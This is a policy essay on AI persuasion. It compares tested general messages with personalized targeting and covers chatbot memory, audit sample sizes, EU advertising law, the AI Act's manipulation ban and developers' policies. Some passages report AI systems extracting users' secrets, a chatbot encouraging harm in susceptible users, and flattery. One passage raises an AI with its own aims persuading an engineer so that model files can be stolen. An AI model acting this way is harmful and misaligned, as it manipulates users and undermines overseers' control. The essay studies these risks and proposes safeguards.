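Testing favors persuaders with web traffic, many users or money, which buys better tests and more airtime. But this advantage is hard to keep, because an allied group can reuse a winning message as soon as it airs, and anyone can download a persuasive model once its developer publishes the files. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen points out that extra training made small and open models as persuasive as frontier ones. Rules that apply only to the largest AI companies would therefore miss many of the people who could use the results of their experiments.

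Personalized modeling favors whoever holds intimate data, which rivals can't copy from a published ad. A chatbot can also collect such data as it talks. Gausen's team studied 16,000 people in deception games that gave players an incentive to keep information from an AI, and found that AI systems were better than humans at extracting their secrets. People using an everyday assistant have less reason to be guarded, so the company running it could learn a great deal about them without buying any data.

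According to Clark, the researchers who tested AI against expert persuaders saw two possible outcomes. Influence could become more concentrated among people who are already powerful, or cheap persuasion could help small charities, public defenders and activists compete with richer opponents. General persuasion seems more likely to help small groups, since a charity can ask a public model for a well-argued appeal without knowing anything about its donors, though it would still have to pay to reach them.

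### What outsiders can see

When millions of people see the same ad, journalists can check it and opponents can answer it once for everyone. If each person gets a different message, opponents may never see the claims they need to answer, and a campaign could make incompatible promises to different voters.

Conversations are harder still to monitor. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) gives three reasons why conversations create new risks. A model can adjust its strategy to each reply, it can change someone's views over a long relationship in steps too small to notice, and humans review very few of the conversations.

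Only the first of these reasons depends on fitting the message to the person. A chatbot that gave everyone the same misleading argument would also escape public criticism, because its conversations are private. But outsiders can find a general slant by asking the chatbot questions from a few new accounts. The Princeton researchers had to recruit real users and work through their accounts to find a slant that depends on memory.

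Testing is also partly hidden from the public. People see the winning ad but not the versions that lost, and they can't see whether the persuader was measuring understanding, anger or donations.

### Small averages and large harms

The extra 0.4 points in the example could come from a slight increase in everyone's chance of being persuaded, or from a 40-point effect on 1 percent of the audience and no effect on anyone else. Both change 40,000 minds, but the second puts far more pressure on 100,000 people, who may be lonely, ill or unusually trusting. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behavior in a few susceptible simulated users is an extreme case of the second.

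These two patterns call for different audits. If people's answers vary as widely as possible, an auditor needs about 490,000 people, split into two random groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 points. An auditor who knows which 1 percent is susceptible needs only about 5,000 people, because the roughly 50 susceptible people among them would show a 40-point difference. Without that knowledge, the auditor loses most of this advantage.

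Even without personal data, testing can also harm people if the persuader measures the wrong thing. Gausen describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people used chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and emotional conversations lifted their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A company that used A/B tests to compare how often users came back could therefore choose a version that made them worse off.

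### Who directs the persuasion

The persuader might be a campaign, a company that owns a popular chatbot, or an AI system pursuing its own aims, and each would need different feedback.

| Persuader | Feedback needed for testing | Feedback needed to model individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Surveys of people who saw each message | Each voter's reactions, which it rarely gets |
| Chatbot company | Ratings, return visits or users' stated opinions | The same information, linked to each user's history |
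| AI system with its own aims | Results pooled from many conversations | A lasting record of how one person responds and acts |

A chatbot company is in the best position to use both routes because it already has the conversations. Ratings and return visits indicate what users like but don't measure what they have come to believe. To steer opinion deliberately, the company would have to ask users for their views or infer them from later conversations.

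Gausen notes that influencing a person can be one step in a larger harm, such as the theft of a model's files. For that, an AI system with its own aims might need to convince only one engineer rather than a population. Average effects on strangers are a poor guide to this danger, since the system could have months of contact with its target and good information about them.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes estimated that persuasion as a separate problem was about a tenth as large as the standard danger of AI systems that seek power against human wishes. But she expected almost every power-seeking scenario to involve some deception. She also thought persuasion might come first, because it takes less long-range planning than seizing power. If so, societies could face persuasive systems under human direction for several years before power-seeking ones. Barnes worried that groups would use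 such persuasive systems to keep their members loyal and shut out other views.

### What EU law says about political ads

The European Union has the most detailed rules on personalized political advertising. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It restricts "targeting techniques", which use personal data to decide who gets an ad, and "ad-delivery techniques", which use personal data to increase an ad's reach. Covering ad delivery matters because a platform's software may choose the audience even when the advertiser doesn't.

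An online advertiser may use these techniques only under three conditions:

- The organization responsible for the data collected them from the person directly, so it can't buy them from a data broker.
- The person explicitly agreed to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The techniques don't involve profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, health or ethnic origin.

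The law also bans using the data of anyone known to be at least a year below voting age. People who refuse consent must be able to use the service without political ads. Parties may still write to their members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to select among them further.

The ban on sensitive data also covers inferences, so an advertiser can't get around it by guessing a person's politics from the pages they visit. This rules out targeting by the trait that worked best in the US evidence, where Tappin and colleagues found that targeting by party alone did as well as targeting by several traits. The law's preamble also suggests that ad services could limit advertisers to combining five categories of data, but that would hardly constrain a campaign that needs only one.

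None of these restrictions prevents a campaign from testing its messages in a survey and showing the most effective one to everyone. General data protection law covers the respondents' answers, and the finished ad needs a label showing who paid for it, but the campaign doesn't need voters' consent to air it. The restrictions can affect a live test on a platform if the platform's software uses personal data to decide who sees each version.

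In the opening example, a campaign that stopped using personal data would lose the 40,000 people it won by personalizing the message and keep the other 100,000. It might also have to pay more to reach persuadable voters, because it could no longer pick them out. The law may therefore push campaigns from personalized modeling toward population-scale experimentation. Some companies already avoid the law's requirements by delivering ads without targeting, according to *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), a summary of a March meeting held by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national data regulators.

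### When platforms leave

Meta and Google have left the EU market for political advertising. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" for its decision to stop carrying these ads that October.

Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that lawmakers should have concentrated on transparency and verifying advertisers, and that adding limits on targeting drove the platforms out of political advertising. The group calculates that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of political ad spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much.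 The group thinks the disappearance of ads probably helped shape the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt.

These spending figures show which parties lost a tool they used, but not how many votes it had won them. Hiding political ads from American users had no detectable effect in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The group's point about visibility is stronger, because platforms kept public records of paid ads and their sponsors, whereas influencers and ranked feeds leave a much less complete record.

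The rules are still taking shape. The EDPB was still drafting its guidelines on targeting when it published its report in June 2026, and participants had told it that even the definition of political advertising was unclear. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a public archive of online political ads opened in October as a voluntary pilot. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announces a meeting on 4 November to review early experience and make compliance easier.

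It is also unclear how far the law covers chatbots. Messages from a campaign's own chatbot probably count as political advertising, but the law covers messages from other organizations only if they are designed to influence a vote or legislation. A commercial assistant whose memory makes its answers drift toward each user's party would probably not meet that test.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

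The EU's AI Act regulates some of what the advertising law leaves out, because its ban on manipulation doesn't depend on personal data. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban in Article 5 as covering "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique also materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

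The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a company can break this rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, because a distorting effect is enough. This matters for systems trained on user feedback, which can learn harmful tactics that nobody chose.

The ban mostly doesn't cover ordinary persuasion, whichever route produced it. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the official guidelines, using AI to personalize ads is not inherently manipulative if the advertiser follows other laws. The same seems true of a tested message that persuades people with accurate information.

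The difficult cases are in between. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They admit the two are hard to separate in practice because a fitness coach may cite real health benefits and shame the client in the same conversation. The most persuasive conversations in the 19-model study also mixed accurate and inaccurate claims. A regulator would have to decide whether those errors amounted to a deceptive technique, and then show significant harm from what may have been a small change in political opinion.

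A therapy chatbot that encourages a user to drink would be a much clearer case. A second ban covers only AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. That list does not include gullibility or dependence on a chatbot, so a regulator might have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement "highly fragmented". EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026.

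### What AI developers promise

The leading developers have treated persuasion differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the dangerous capabilities tracked in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safety requirements for its most capable models. The company said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

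Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's main safety policy has focused on other dangers, such as help with building weapons, while its usage policy covers political persuasion. In 2025, the company relaxed that policy's broad ban on campaign content but still forbade using its models to target voters. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed.

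Like the EU's advertising law, Anthropic's 2025 rule permits general political content but restricts targeting. Google DeepMind's threshold could cover either route because it is based on how much a model can change people's beliefs and behavior. But rules for customers don't limit what a developer learns from its own users, so the developer's A/B tests and training on user approval need separate scrutiny.

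### Does memory deserve special attention?

Miranda Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and wrote *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay in AI policy researcher Helen Toner's newsletter. She argues that safety tests usually examine a model in isolation, while some risks arise only when the model is combined with what it has stored about a person. A model could pass every test on an account with no history and still behave badly toward someone whose fears and debts are stored in its memory.

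Toner points out in her introduction that Facebook used data to identify moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers, and that some chatbot users have already suffered psychosis. She doubts that companies are on track to understand such harms, let alone prevent them.

Bogen also reports that users have little control over memory. When her team asked systems to delete stored facts, some confirmed the deletion, and only further questioning showed that they still had the information. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could not, and the essay gives no failure rate, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Even when deletion works, the same facts may remain in old conversations that the user has to delete separately.

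Gausen supports part of this argument. Automated tests can show that a model produces manipulative replies, but their effect depends on the user, the length of the relationship and the setting. Her team therefore prefers randomized trials with people. These are much slower and more expensive than automated tests, and even a large trial would miss harm to a very small group unless the researchers looked for it.

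The opposing argument is that attention to microtargeting distracts from general persuasion and false claims. In the 19-model study, the best prompt increased persuasion far more than personal data did, and it made some models less accurate. A regulator who focused on personal data could overlook a persuasive but inaccurate chatbot that misleads people without using their data. Barnes warns more broadly that worries about persuasion are "likely to get overblown", as she thought they had been with social media.

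For elections, the opposing case is stronger on current evidence, because general arguments have moved average opinion more than the use of personal data has. It is much weaker for harm to individuals, because the studies behind it measured averages, mostly after a single conversation. They would have missed a chatbot that seriously harmed one user in a thousand over several months. Developers should test for both, using general questions to measure accuracy and accounts with realistic histories to look for harm to susceptible users.

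### Matching safeguards to routes

Most safeguards work better against one route than the other.

| Safeguard | Tested general messages | Messages fitted to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on personal data | Little effect | Remove much of the information used for fitting |
| Public archive of messages | Lets opponents find and answer the winner | Works only if it includes every version |
| Accuracy checks | Can correct a claim once for everyone | Must also cover private replies |
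| Log of experiments | Shows what the persuader measured and chose | Must include results for different kinds of people |
| Limits on memory | No effect | Remove the history but not what a person writes today |

The evidence on disclosure is discouraging. Popup warnings did not reduce the advantage of personality-matched ads, and one speaker at the EDPB's meeting cited internal research with a similar result. Telling people that they are talking to an AI has not reliably made them harder to persuade either. Disclosure is still useful to journalists and regulators, who can act on the information even if voters ignore it.

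The EU's advertising law already requires those who target political ads to keep records of their methods, publish an annual assessment of the risks, and explain any use of AI. Approved researchers, journalists and election observers can request information about the targeting free of charge. Participants at the EDPB's meeting proposed going further, with records that would let regulators reconstruct a campaign from data collection to ad delivery.

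These records cover targeting, so a campaign that only tests general messages has no equivalent duty to report its experiments. A useful log of those experiments would list the versions tested, the outcome measured, the results for different groups and the reason for the final choice. It should also include expert testers' comments, since A/B results alone would have made OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o look safe.

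Outside audits can find things that a company didn't measure. The Princeton project needed only 160 users to detect a small effect of memory on ChatGPT's answers, but testing whether the answers change beliefs takes far more people. Auditors can also lose access to a platform. Bogen recalls that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying how personalized ads spread misinformation, saying that their work violated users' privacy.

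Limits on memory have the least direct evidence behind them. Nobody has shown that turning memory off protects users from harmful persuasion, and doing so would remove a feature many people find useful. A narrower rule could stop an assistant from using stored facts about someone's health, finances or politics when it discusses an election or recommends a purchase. Researchers could test such a rule by randomly assigning it to some users and following them for several months, paying particular attention to those who rely on the assistant most.
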